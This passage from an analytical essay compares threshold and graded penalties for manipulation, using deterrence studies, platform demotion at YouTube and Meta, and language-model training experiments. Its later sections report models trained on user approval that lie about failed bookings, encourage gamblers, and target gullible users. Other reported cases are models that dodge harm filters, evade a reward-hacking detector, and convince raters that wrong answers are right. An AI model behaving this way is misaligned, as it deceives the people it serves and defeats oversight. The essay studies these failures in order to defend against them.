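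The study is a limited guide to penalties in general because it covered only ten centres in one city and the fine was very small. A much larger fine would presumably have reduced lateness, whatever parents thought it meant. The fine was also the same for any delay over ten minutes, so the study did not test a penalty that rises with the length of the delay. It does show that introducing a small fine can increase lateness, which the simple theory of deterrence rules out.

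A graded penalty on manipulation seems especially likely to be treated as a fee, because its lowest penalties are small by design. A company fined 50 euros for a slightly misleading countdown timer, for example, may regard the fine as a licence to use it. A regulator could make this less likely by stating that the conduct is wrong at every penalty level, or by warning companies that repetition will bring larger fines. Neither remedy would change the expected penalty for a single timer, so neither would affect a model that counts only points.

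### What carries over to a trained system

Some of this evidence is more useful to an AI developer than the rest, because the adviser in training differs from drivers, students and parents.

Salience matters mostly for people. A driver has to know the schedule to respond to it, but the adviser doesn't, because the training process calculates the penalty for each message and adjusts the adviser accordingly, however complicated the formula. The drawback that Traxler and colleagues weighed against the benefit of a smooth schedule therefore largely disappears in training. It remains for rules that people must read and follow, such as a law addressed to companies or a platform's terms for advertisers.

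The weak bunching on the Autobahn should not reassure a developer who uses a threshold, because much of the weakness probably comes from inaccurate speedometers, misunderstood tolerances and mistaken beliefs about cameras, none of which affects the adviser. If training scores every message by the same rule, the adviser can get much closer to the threshold than a driver can. The absence of bunching at the highest notches is more relevant, because it may show what happens when the gain is large and the expected penalty small. The adviser similarly chose to be almost fully deceptive when the fine was only 2 points.

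A secret line is also less likely to work on a model trained by reinforcement learning than on drivers. Fewer than 4 percent of the cars in Říčany got even one ticket in four years, so most drivers had little chance to find the cut-off. If a developer hid a line somewhere among the hundred small steps from the plain report to the lie, someone who could send test messages and observe the penalties would need at most seven to find it, by halving the remaining range each time. Reinforcement learning searches less efficiently, but it can try thousands of messages. The lottery's odds would also soon become clear. After a thousand messages to which 13 percent of raters would object, the observed share of objections would typically be within about one percentage point of 13.

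Training that maximizes average reward does not produce the extra caution that Baker and colleagues found. For any one message, a 30 percent chance of a penalty also has the same effect in such training whether it comes from disagreement or from checking three messages in ten.

A reward formula also has no equivalent of the guilt parents feel about arriving late, so under the formula a small penalty always makes manipulation slightly less attractive than no penalty. But language models learn from a great deal of human writing, and might draw some broader lesson from a penalty, as drivers did from a ticket. Studies of people cannot establish whether models do this.

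Even in training, an adviser may have too little experience with a tactic to learn that it is penalized. If it has tried a new tactic only ten times and 13 percent of raters would object, there is about a one in four chance that a single-rater lottery has not yet imposed any penalty. Training may then reinforce the tactic before the first objection arrives. Drawing more raters for unfamiliar tactics would give the adviser earlier warning.

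A company that tests thousands of versions of a web page is more like the adviser than a driver, because it can learn at what point complaints begin even if all its employees misjudge the risk.

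## Platforms that demote content near the line

People who make posts and videos for a living also learn quickly what works, because platforms show them how many people watched, clicked and commented. If the most provocative permitted posts do best, many creators will make more of them. Some platforms have tried to weaken this incentive through demotion, which leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Demotion penalizes content that no rule forbids, and platforms have applied it to sensational and false content of all kinds, only some of which is manipulative.

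### Facebook's plan to reverse the incentive

In November 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long note called *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. Its full text survives in an email released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020).

1. People engage more with sensational content, as tabloids and cable news have long known.
2. Facebook's research suggested that engagement rises, on average, as a post gets close to the line between allowed and forbidden content. This happens wherever the company draws the line, even when people say afterwards that they disliked the post.
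3. Creators who want attention therefore do best just short of the line.
4. Moving the line would not help, because the same pattern would appear at the new one.
5. Facebook should instead train AI systems to recognise borderline content and show it to fewer people the closer it comes to the line. Creators would then lose by approaching it.

The adviser faces the same situation under a threshold prohibition, with the engineer's approval in place of an audience. Zuckerberg reported the same pattern in revealing photos and in offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, and thought it might also apply to the groups people join. The company first focused on clickbait and misinformation.

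He illustrated the proposal with curves but published no data behind them, so outsiders could not check how steeply engagement rises, or whether it rises on every platform. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, quote YouTube's chief product officer as denying that extreme content gets more engagement.

The size of the demotion needed depends on how steeply engagement rises as posts approach the line. Suppose a harmless post gets 100 reactions per 1,000 viewers, a post at the line gets 200, and the number rises evenly in between. The table compares two ways of reducing an audience that would otherwise be 1,000 people.

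| Post | Reactions per 1,000 viewers | Total if reach falls evenly to half at the line | Total if reach falls evenly to zero at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Halfway to the line | 150 | 113 | 75 |
| At the line | 200 | 100 | 0 |

Halving the audience at the line removes the advantage of the most extreme posts, but posts between harmless and extreme still do better than harmless ones. To reverse the incentive everywhere, reach must fall faster, in percentage terms, than engagement rises, starting with the mildest borderline content.

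### How YouTube finds borderline videos

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1 percent of its content. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

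YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, published that December, describes the procedure. Outside evaluators judge the quality of a video using public guidelines, and each video receives up to nine opinions. Certified experts judge some subjects. Doctors, for example, assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains machine learning models on the evaluators' consensus and uses them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the system to every market in which it operated. It aimed to keep views of borderline videos recommended to non-subscribers below 0.5 percent.

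Nine opinions could give a rough estimate of the objection share, but training on a consensus discards much of that information, as it did with the film dialogues. It is also unclear from YouTube's descriptions whether a video with a slightly higher score loses slightly more recommendations. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) describes the policy as excluding the selected videos from recommendations altogether. If that is right, YouTube added a second threshold below the first, and Zuckerberg's argument against moving the line applies to it too.

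In December 2019, YouTube reported that after more than 30 changes, the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70 percent on average. It compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January, when it began making the changes. YouTube decided which videos counted as borderline and measured how long people watched them. If it used the same models to demote videos and to count them, the result would leave out any borderline videos the models missed.

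The figure also leaves out viewing by subscribers, who may matter most. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, cites earlier work on real users. Those with high levels of racial resentment saw more extremist content than others because they typically subscribed to extremist channels.

### What outsiders found

Faddoul and colleagues tested YouTube's claim independently. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the first 20 "watch next" recommendations on the latest video from each of more than a thousand news and information channels. They kept the 1,000 videos recommended most often that day and used a classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory. When they checked the classifier on 340 new videos, a human annotator judged about 70 percent of those with a score of 0.7 to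 be conspiratorial. A penalty based on predicted votes would need predictions that match human judgments about this well.

The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10 percent in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3 percent in June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues consider this mostly consistent with YouTube's announcements. But when they gave more weight to recommendations from popular videos, the share rose again after May 2019 and ended only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the policy. The 40 percent figure is compatible with the 70 percent figure because the first is for recommendations of conspiracy videos to people who are not logged in, and the second is for watch time of a broader category.

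They also found that YouTube rarely recommended videos on the topics named in its announcement but still regularly recommended other conspiracy theories, including QAnon and alternative histories of the pyramids. A platform that demoted manipulation could likewise catch its published examples, such as false countdown timers, and miss guilt trips. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) reports that YouTube could still encourage people to seek out misinformation to some extent, and that the amount on a given topic changed over time. It recommends continuous independent audits for that reason.

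Zuckerberg's main prediction was that creators would make less provocative content. The closest evidence comes from Buntain and colleagues, who counted how often people shared YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the January 2019 announcement and compared the counts with projections from earlier trends. Sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified declined steadily on both sites, as did sharing of videos from a group of politically extreme channels. Sharing of mainstream news increased, so a general loss of interest in YouTube is an unlikely explanation.

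However, sharing of videos from a larger set, drawn from channels that specialised in conspiracy theories, rose on Reddit and showed no clear change on Twitter. Buntain and colleagues worry that YouTube may have promoted less overtly harmful conspiracy content by suppressing the worst. Creators might have learned to stay just below the new threshold, or viewers might have turned to whatever was still easy to find. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measured sharing rather than production, and YouTube does not disclose which videos it demotes.

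### Meta's retreat

Facebook did not publish a full list of what it demoted until September 2021, almost three years after Zuckerberg's note. In *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*, Stepanov (2021) cited creators' incentives as one of the company's reasons for demoting content.

The company was demoting posts on two grounds. Some came close to breaking a rule without doing so, like a suggestive photo that everyone agrees is permitted. Others probably broke a rule but nobody had confirmed it, like an advertisement for what could be a real gun or a paintball gun.

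Meta stopped demoting borderline content for everyone in October 2023, according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025). It switched to personalized ranking, which shows such content less to people who prefer not to see it. This resembles a penalty based on the objection share, because a creator loses only the viewers who mind. But, like that penalty, it misses manipulation that people do not notice. Inferring preferences from clicks would also be unreliable, because Zuckerberg found that people engage with posts they dislike.

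Meta's January 2025 reversal concerned the second ground. In a blog post quoted in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025), Meta executive Joel Kaplan wrote, "We also demote too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards." He said Meta would end most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Platformer learned from sources and an internal document that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalizing misinformation in the country, although its own analyses had shown that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90 percent. Meta declined to comment.

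Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog, interpreted the change as a choice between two kinds of error: suppressing too much acceptable speech and letting through too much harmful speech. Zuckerberg had come to think Meta was doing too much of the first. This interpretation seems right, but Meta did not publish estimates of how many permitted posts its demotions had affected or how much harm they had prevented, so outsiders could not judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

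Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* lists hate speech, bullying, scams and terrorism among the subjects for which a predicted violation can still reduce a post's reach. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the reduction may depend on the system's confidence in its prediction and how often the person has broken the rules. In July 2025 the company deleted fourteen more guidelines, including one on sensational health claims. Meta (2026) said in a report on the second half of 2025 that it was still evaluating how far the January changes should apply to its services in Europe.

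### Fewer mistakes, of one kind

Meta has since reported fewer errors. It said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, and in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut them by more than 75 percent. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) included its first worldwide figures for precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. It reported precision above 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

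A platform can reduce its mistakes simply by removing less. Social Media Today criticized Meta on this ground, saying it was letting through content its systems could have caught. Meta reported that violating content remained about as common as before in most areas, although violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15 percent of views in late 2025 to 0.20 percent in mid-2026, which Meta attributed to world events. In a test by the Anti-Defamation League, an advocacy group, Instagram removed only 19 of 253 accounts and posts that researchers had reported as hateful or extremist, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The group chose the items itself, so the result does not measure how common such content is or how much the policy change contributed.

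Later in 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that new AI moderation systems were removing legitimate posts and leaving users with few ways to appeal. Meta replied that in tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and caught 10 percent more violations (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026).

None of these figures gives an error rate for demotion. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company has people check samples of the content it acted against and count how much of it broke a rule. For borderline content, this method would give a precision of zero even if the system worked perfectly, because such content breaks no rule. An auditor would instead have to check whether each post had lost the right amount of reach, which requires agreement on how close to the line the post was.

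### Who pays for a penalty based on predictions

Suppose a platform extends demotion to manipulative advertising. A classifier estimates the percentage chance that an advertisement is manipulative, and the platform reduces the advertisement's audience by that percentage. The estimates are accurate, so 5 in 100 advertisements rated at 5% are manipulative. Without demotion, every advertisement would reach the same number of people.

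| Score | Advertisements | Audience each loses | Total loss, in full audiences | Loss to innocent advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 475 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 30% | 150 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90% | 90 | 9 |

Innocent advertisements account for 589 of the 740 lost audiences, or about 80 percent. This happens even though the classifier has made no systematic error, because most advertising in the example is innocent and even a small reduction across all of it adds up. If the platform demoted only advertisements with a score of 0.9, as a policy requiring greater confidence might, the innocent share of lost audiences would fall to 10 percent, but 650 of the 740 manipulative advertisements would keep their full audience.

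The conclusion depends on reading the score as the probability that an advertisement is manipulative. If 0.05 instead means that the advertisement is slightly manipulative, losing 5 percent of its audience may be fair. A platform that combines both meanings in one score can't tell an advertiser whether the penalty is for a mild fault or a suspected one.

A charity might raise money with a real photograph of a hungry child and accurate facts about famine. If the classifier gives this appeal a score of 0.3, the charity loses nearly a third of its audience. The charity would notice at once if the platform removed the appeal, but it cannot easily tell whether a smaller audience is due to a demotion or a dull photograph. Unless the platform discloses the demotion, the charity may not know there is a decision to contest.

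Facebook introduced appeals in 2018, starting with removals, and planned to extend them to decisions on posts that users had reported. Zuckerberg observed that posts that are hard to judge the first time are often hard to judge on appeal. This is a greater problem for a graded penalty, because a charity, for example, would have to argue that its message deserved a penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and a reviewer may have no better basis for one number than for the other.

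European regulators have begun to demand better appeals. In October 2025 the European Commission found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they disputed a moderation decision or provide evidence. TV3's *„Facebook“ ir „Instagram“ supaprastins pranešimų ir skundų teikimą ES* reports that Meta promised to change this, and that the Commission has since made those promises binding and given the company four months to carry them out. Users will be able to describe the situation and attach up to three files, though this helps only people who know about the decision.

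Still, there is a good case for reducing reach instead of removing content. If a platform mistakenly demotes the charity's appeal instead of removing it, the charity loses only part of its audience, because people who subscribe to its channel or search for the video can still find it. Buntain and colleagues add that deletion can reinforce claims of censorship and so help the deleted material spread. Platforms also have to recommend some things over others anyway, so creators have a weaker claim to be recommended than to be allowed to speak.

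That last argument doesn't apply to every kind of manipulation. The adviser sends its message to one engineer, so 70 percent delivery isn't possible. A designer who wants a graded penalty in that case has to use points or money, which the adviser loses even if its message turns out to be innocent.

A platform that demotes messages could tell each advertiser how much reach it lost each month and for which kinds of message. An advertiser would rarely bother to contest a 5 percent loss on one message, but 200 such losses add up to ten full audiences. The platform could then have new raters judge a random sample of the demoted messages and correct the classifier if it had been too strict. Publishing the scores would help manipulators find tactics the classifier misses, so the platform might disclose the monthly totals and the reasons but keep the score of each new variant private.

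## What training experiments with language models show

An AI developer can apply a penalty during training and so change what the adviser writes, whereas a platform penalizes messages that people have already written. The most relevant experiments trained models on the approval of simulated users, filtered out harmful conversations, or used graded rewards on tasks other than manipulation. None compared how manipulative models became when trained with a threshold penalty and with a graded one.

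### Three ways to add a penalty

The simplest method is to subtract the penalty from the reward. If a message earns *r* points of approval and is manipulative to degree *x*, training maximizes *r* − λ*x*, where λ is a fixed weight. A second method sets a limit on average harm and lets the weight vary. In Safe RLHF (2023), one model scores how helpful an answer is and another scores how harmful it is. The weight on harm rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. A third method discards harmful messages and trains on the rest. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two methods as forms of one problem and notes that a finite weight does not always enforce the limit exactly, which was also true of the adviser's quadratic penalty.

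A limit on the average can permit rare but serious manipulation. Suppose the limit is 0.05, and the adviser lies to 2 engineers in 100 and reports plainly to the others. The average degree of manipulation is 0.02, which is below the limit, so the weight on harm falls towards zero. With a fixed weight, the adviser would receive the full penalty for each lie, however rare.

The calculations for the adviser also assumed that training finds the single most profitable message. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that developers usually maximize reward while limiting how far the model departs from a fixed starting model. The ideal solution multiplies each message's probability under the starting model by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model.

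If β is 1 point and everything is measured against the plain report, the message at the line gains 3.75 points under the threshold prohibition at 0.5, so it becomes about 43 times as likely as before. The lie gains 5 points and loses 6, so it becomes about a third as likely. A linear penalty of 10 points per unit removed all manipulation in the earlier calculations, but here it leaves a slight slant of degree 0.1 about 95 percent as likely as before, because the net loss on that message is only 0.05 points. The developer needs a penalty well above the gain to make slight manipulation rare.

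### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and put it in four kinds of conversation.

- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and gives high ratings to replies that encourage it.
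- In booking assistance, the model tries to book a ticket or a hotel and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about errors.
- In action advice, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Users who try it have a good experience, which raises their ratings in the rest of the conversation.
- In political questions, a user prefers replies that agree with his or her ideology.

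Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the process with new conversations. They had about 128,000 conversation openings and never reused one within a run, so the model could not do well by memorizing them.

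Before training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some cases of action advice. Within a few rounds of training, it behaved harmfully in all four. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from her workplace to sell was more like a temporary loan, and it told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Training also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

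These results show what training can produce when ratings reward harm, but not how often real users give such ratings. Parts of the set-up also made deception easy for the model to discover. The booking assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it.

In a second experiment on therapy talk, only some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, rewarded harmful replies. The model's input included notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the team's blog post on the experiment, argues that the number of gameable conversations probably matters more than their share.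 If so, a company with millions of users would have more than enough of these conversations for a model to learn this behavior.

The model could learn to target gameable users even from notes that did not mention gullibility. In one variation, half the users were gameable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the gameable users faster than it had with the original notes. When the openings gave no clue and the model had to rely on the conversation itself, 75 percent of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, but so were 20 percent of those with other users.

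Targeting of this kind is hard to find by sampling. If a model manipulates only 2 percent of its users and a developer shows raters 100 random conversations, the sample has a 13 percent chance of containing no manipulated users. General tests may also miss the targeting. On one sycophancy benchmark, where a higher score means more sycophancy, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored 0.13. Mixing ordinary safety data into therapy training lowered the score to 0.06 but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total.

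### Four filters and a hidden threshold

Williams and colleagues then tried to remove the harm by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations before training. They compared four filters.

| Filter | What the judge decides | What happens to a harmful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Harmful or not | The researchers discard it |
| Constitution | Harmful or not, by a long list of principles | The researchers discard it |
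| Five-point | How harmful, from 1 to 5 | The researchers discard it if the score is above 2 |
| Negative training | Harmful or not | It becomes an example of what to avoid |

For the five-point filter, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge gives 1 a probability of 75 percent and 4 a probability of 25 percent, the score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4, or 1.75, and the filter keeps the conversation. At 60 and 40 percent, the score is 2.2 and the filter removes it. This produces a fine-grained scale, though it gives a mild fault and a suspected serious one the same score.

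The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best across the four environments. The five-point scale and negative training each seemed to have some advantage, but combining them did not add the advantages together. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead. When a ticket search failed for a customer who wanted to see *Swan Lake*, the model didn't mention the failure and suggested that the ballet's slow pace might not suit her.

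This example shows optimization moving from a clear case to a borderline one. A user would eventually discover a lie about a booking, while advice about slow ballets looks harmless out of context. However, the tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made discouragement an obvious alternative. Without that instruction, the model might have found another way around the filter.

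The filters failed in two ways. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations reached the training data. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harm, leaving conversations much less harmful than the model's usual output, but a model trained on them still learned to produce harmful replies.

The blog post suggests an explanation for the second failure. Users may consistently prefer the slightly more harmful conversations among those that pass the filter, and the model may extrapolate from that preference. For example, suppose a filter discards every message above degree 0.25, and the best-rated messages that remain are around 0.2 while the worst-rated are around 0.05. Training then favours whatever distinguishes the best-rated messages from the worst-rated, perhaps more sympathy and fewer warnings.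 A message at 0.6 has even more sympathy and even fewer warnings, and the filter has removed every such message, so nothing in the data counts against it.

If this explanation is right, a threshold on training data can do worse than the calculations predicted. The optimizing adviser stopped at the threshold because it would have been fined for going further. A filter imposes no fine, so it may not even stop a model from crossing the threshold. Negative training teaches the model to avoid harmful messages, but it didn't clearly solve the problem either, though it used yes-or-no judgments and could penalize only messages the judge recognized as harmful.

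The five-point filter also doesn't test a graded penalty, because a score of 1.9 has the same effect as a score of 1, and 2.1 has the same effect as 5. The researchers could have applied a graded penalty with the scores they already had, by subtracting the harm score from the user's rating. The next table uses invented scores to compare their filter with a graded penalty that subtracts either 2 or 3 points for each point of harm above 1.

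| Reply to a user who wants to gamble | User's rating | Harm score | After the filter | With a slope of 2 | With a slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and a warning | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sympathy without a warning | 8 | 1.9 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Encouragement | 9 | 3 | discarded | 5 | 3 |

With the filter, the reply without a warning scores 2 points higher than the reply with one. A graded penalty with a slope of 2 reduces that lead to 0.2, and only the steeper slope puts the reply with a warning first. So a graded penalty would have worked only if its slope were steep enough, and nobody knew in advance how steep that was.

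Williams and colleagues also used a cut-off to measure their results. For most of the harms, they rated each conversation from 1 to 10, rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and reported the share above 0.5. By this measure, a filter that lowered harm from 0.9 to 0.6 would appear to have no effect, while one that lowered it from 0.55 to 0.45 would appear to eliminate the harm. A trial of graded penalties should report the whole distribution of scores.

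### Graded rewards on other tasks

Other researchers have compared graded rewards with yes-or-no rewards, though for different purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a yes-or-no reward as two plateaus with a cliff between them. Many training methods have a model answer the same prompt several times and reinforce the answers that score above the group's average, so they have nothing to reinforce when every answer gets the same score.

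The same problem could affect a threshold prohibition both below and above the threshold. Suppose the adviser writes eight versions of a message with degrees of manipulation between 0.1 and 0.4. None passes the threshold of 0.5, so the adviser learns nothing from the penalty. Now suppose the eight versions lie between 0.6 and 0.9. All eight lose the same number of points, which cancels out when the method subtracts the average. Training then depends only on approval and pushes the adviser towards 0.9, even though every message received the full penalty. With a graded penalty, the version at 0.6 would lose fewer points than the version at 0.9, so training could push the adviser back towards less manipulation. This seems to be the strongest practical argument for a graded penalty when a model already manipulates people.

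But a graded reward can make matters worse if it measures the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* reports that a search agent rewarded for how far its answers overlapped with the correct ones made too many tool calls, and its training collapsed. The overlap score was graded, but it didn't account for cost or for whether the answers were grounded. A penalty based on the number of urgent words would also be graded, but the adviser could learn to avoid it by inventing deadlines in a calm tone.

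*RubricRL* (2025) found that yes-or-no scores worked better than continuous ones for training an image-generation model. On a test of how well images matched their descriptions, the model trained on yes-or-no scores reached 84.7 percent and the one trained on continuous scores 81.7 percent. The difference was larger when the model had to give the right colours to the right objects, at 76.5 against 67.3 percent. The researchers think that yes-or-no scores suit criteria with a clear right answer, such as the number of objects, while finer scores help with nuance, such as colour.

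This is one comparison on one benchmark, but it fits the earlier suggestion that the penalty should jump for clear deceit, such as an invented deadline, and rise gradually for borderline conduct, such as slanted emphasis.

Many developers already use graded scores. One baseline method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) takes an AI judge's rating from 1 to 10, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and uses it directly as the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes checklists whose total is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A checklist for the adviser might take off 10 points for an invented deadline, 4 for leaving the failed tests out of the first paragraph, and 1 for flattery. If the judge answers each question with yes or no, the total rises in small jumps, and the adviser can exploit each one separately. For example, it might avoid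 the 4-point penalty by mentioning the failed tests in the last words of a very long first paragraph.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents a method that lets the list of penalties change during training. In clinical counselling, one of its two tasks, the first new penalty was added at step 5, for what the paper calls "pre-emptive insight attribution" (presumably, crediting clients with insights they haven't yet had). Some penalties had to be restored after the researchers dropped them. The method makes sense for manipulation because a fixed list can't cover tactics that the adviser finds later, but someone or something has to notice each new tactic.

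Adding penalties has a drawback, however. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training with unverified rewards from the real world, penalized echoing, repetition, lack of diversity and other faults all at once. The combined penalties outweighed the positive rewards, which were usually between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and the model learned to repeat its prompts, apparently because that was the safest output. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent to correct this. Similarly, the adviser stayed silent rather than report honestly when the fine was very large.

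### Graded penalties on sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people or flatter them to please them, and some forms are borderline cases of manipulation. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty on sycophancy with a safe zone like the one described earlier. A program measures how closely the emotions in a reply match those in the user's message. Replies with a similarity of up to 0.3 receive no penalty, and above that the penalty is 0.1 times the excess. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 therefore loses 0.05 points.

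The proposal is a theoretical starting point. A reply could lose at most 0.07 points, so the penalty would work only if emotional mirroring earned very little. It also measures mirroring rather than manipulation. A sincere condolence message may match the recipient's sadness, and the adviser could hide three failed tests in a completely neutral tone.

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one marked as better, with a graded penalty on sycophancy. The pairs together taught the models to be sycophantic, although no single pair did. In their tests, methods that changed only the data or only how the models learned from each pair did not prevent the sycophancy. This resembles the series of a hundred messages, where nobody could object to any one step.

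Their own method measures how much a model relies on sycophancy when it prefers one answer to another. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that represents sycophancy, estimate how much the preference would change if activity in that direction changed, and add the square of this estimate to the training loss. The model may still recognize that an answer flatters the user, but training penalizes it for preferring the answer for that reason. The penalty reduced sycophancy without changing the data and preserved the models' general abilities.

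This result is encouraging for graded penalties because the penalty is continuous and concerns conduct close to manipulation. It also does not depend on a rater noticing anything in a particular answer. But the penalty was compared with other kinds of methods, not with a threshold on the same measurement, so the benefit may come from looking inside the model and have little to do with grading the penalty. The penalty is also weak near zero because it is squared, like the adviser's quadratic penalty.

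### A reward signal that weakened the others

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a product update in which the balance between reward signals went wrong. The update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was fully released on 25 April 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

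The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company considered it separately.

For example, suppose the main signal takes 2 points off an agreeable but misleading reply, and each of three changes adds 0.8 points. The reply scores 1.2 points below an honest one with any one change and 0.4 points below with any two, but 0.4 points above with all three. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

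A fixed penalty, however carefully chosen, therefore offers no lasting protection, because any later change that makes manipulation more rewarding can outweigh it. A weight that adjusts to keep sycophancy below a limit, as in Safe RLHF, would have increased in response. But adjusting the weight requires measuring sycophancy, and none of the company's pre-release tests did that. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

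### Raters who have been convinced

A manipulative message may persuade the person who is supposed to object to it, as the users who liked the update illustrate. The penalty then falls as the manipulation improves. Speeding penalties do not have this problem, because driving faster does not make the camera less accurate.

In the lottery with a fine of 6, about 73 percent of raters would object to false urgency at degree 0.6. The expected fine is 4.4 points and the gain is 4.2, so the adviser does better with the plain report. Suppose the adviser becomes more convincing, and half the raters who would have objected now believe that the engineer really must decide tonight. The share of objectors falls to 37 percent and the expected fine to 2.2 points. The message now scores 2.0 points more than the plain report, which also makes it better than the adviser's previous best choice, the slant at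 0.31.

The developer could double the fine to make up for this. In general, if a message convinces a fraction *m* of its potential objectors, the fine must be multiplied by 1/(1 − *m*). If the message convinces 90 percent of them, the fine must be ten times as large, and if it convinces all of them, no fine is large enough. But larger fines also penalize the plain report more, as the earlier calculations showed.

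Everyone notices the deadline, but the raters think it is genuine, so this problem differs from that of tactics few people notice. A graded penalty has no advantage over a threshold here, since both depend on the same mistaken judgments. A severity score could be worse than a vote, because a rater who believes the deadline may give the message credit for warning about it.

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and others found that training on human feedback can teach language models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right. The raters were outside evaluators rather than the users the answers were meant to help. Williams and colleagues expect users to be even easier to exploit, because a model usually has some information about the user it is talking to but none about the annotator who will rate it.

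Later work has found a similar problem, which Fel and colleagues call circumvention, when the rater is a detector inside the model. In one experiment, they penalized a model whenever a detector found signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task. The penalty suppressed the hacking. But when training could also alter the internal activity that the detector measured, the original detector became much less reliable, though a newly fitted one could still find the concept. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, a detector that read a frozen copy of the original model worked better than detectors the researchers kept updating, and it left the trained model easier to monitor. A developer who relies on human raters could partly copy this approach by bringing in raters who have not spent weeks reading the adviser's messages.

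### Bystanders and delayed ratings

One reply is that someone other than the recipient should judge the message, because bystanders are not being asked for approval and have no reason to feel flattered. In a therapy-style conversation, a user who wants to gamble may be grateful for encouragement, but any outsider can see that it is harmful. A panel of bystanders would also be a good defence against targeting if it saw the messages sent to the 2 percent of users who are targeted. A developer could ensure this by sampling more heavily from conversations in which the model departed from its usual advice.

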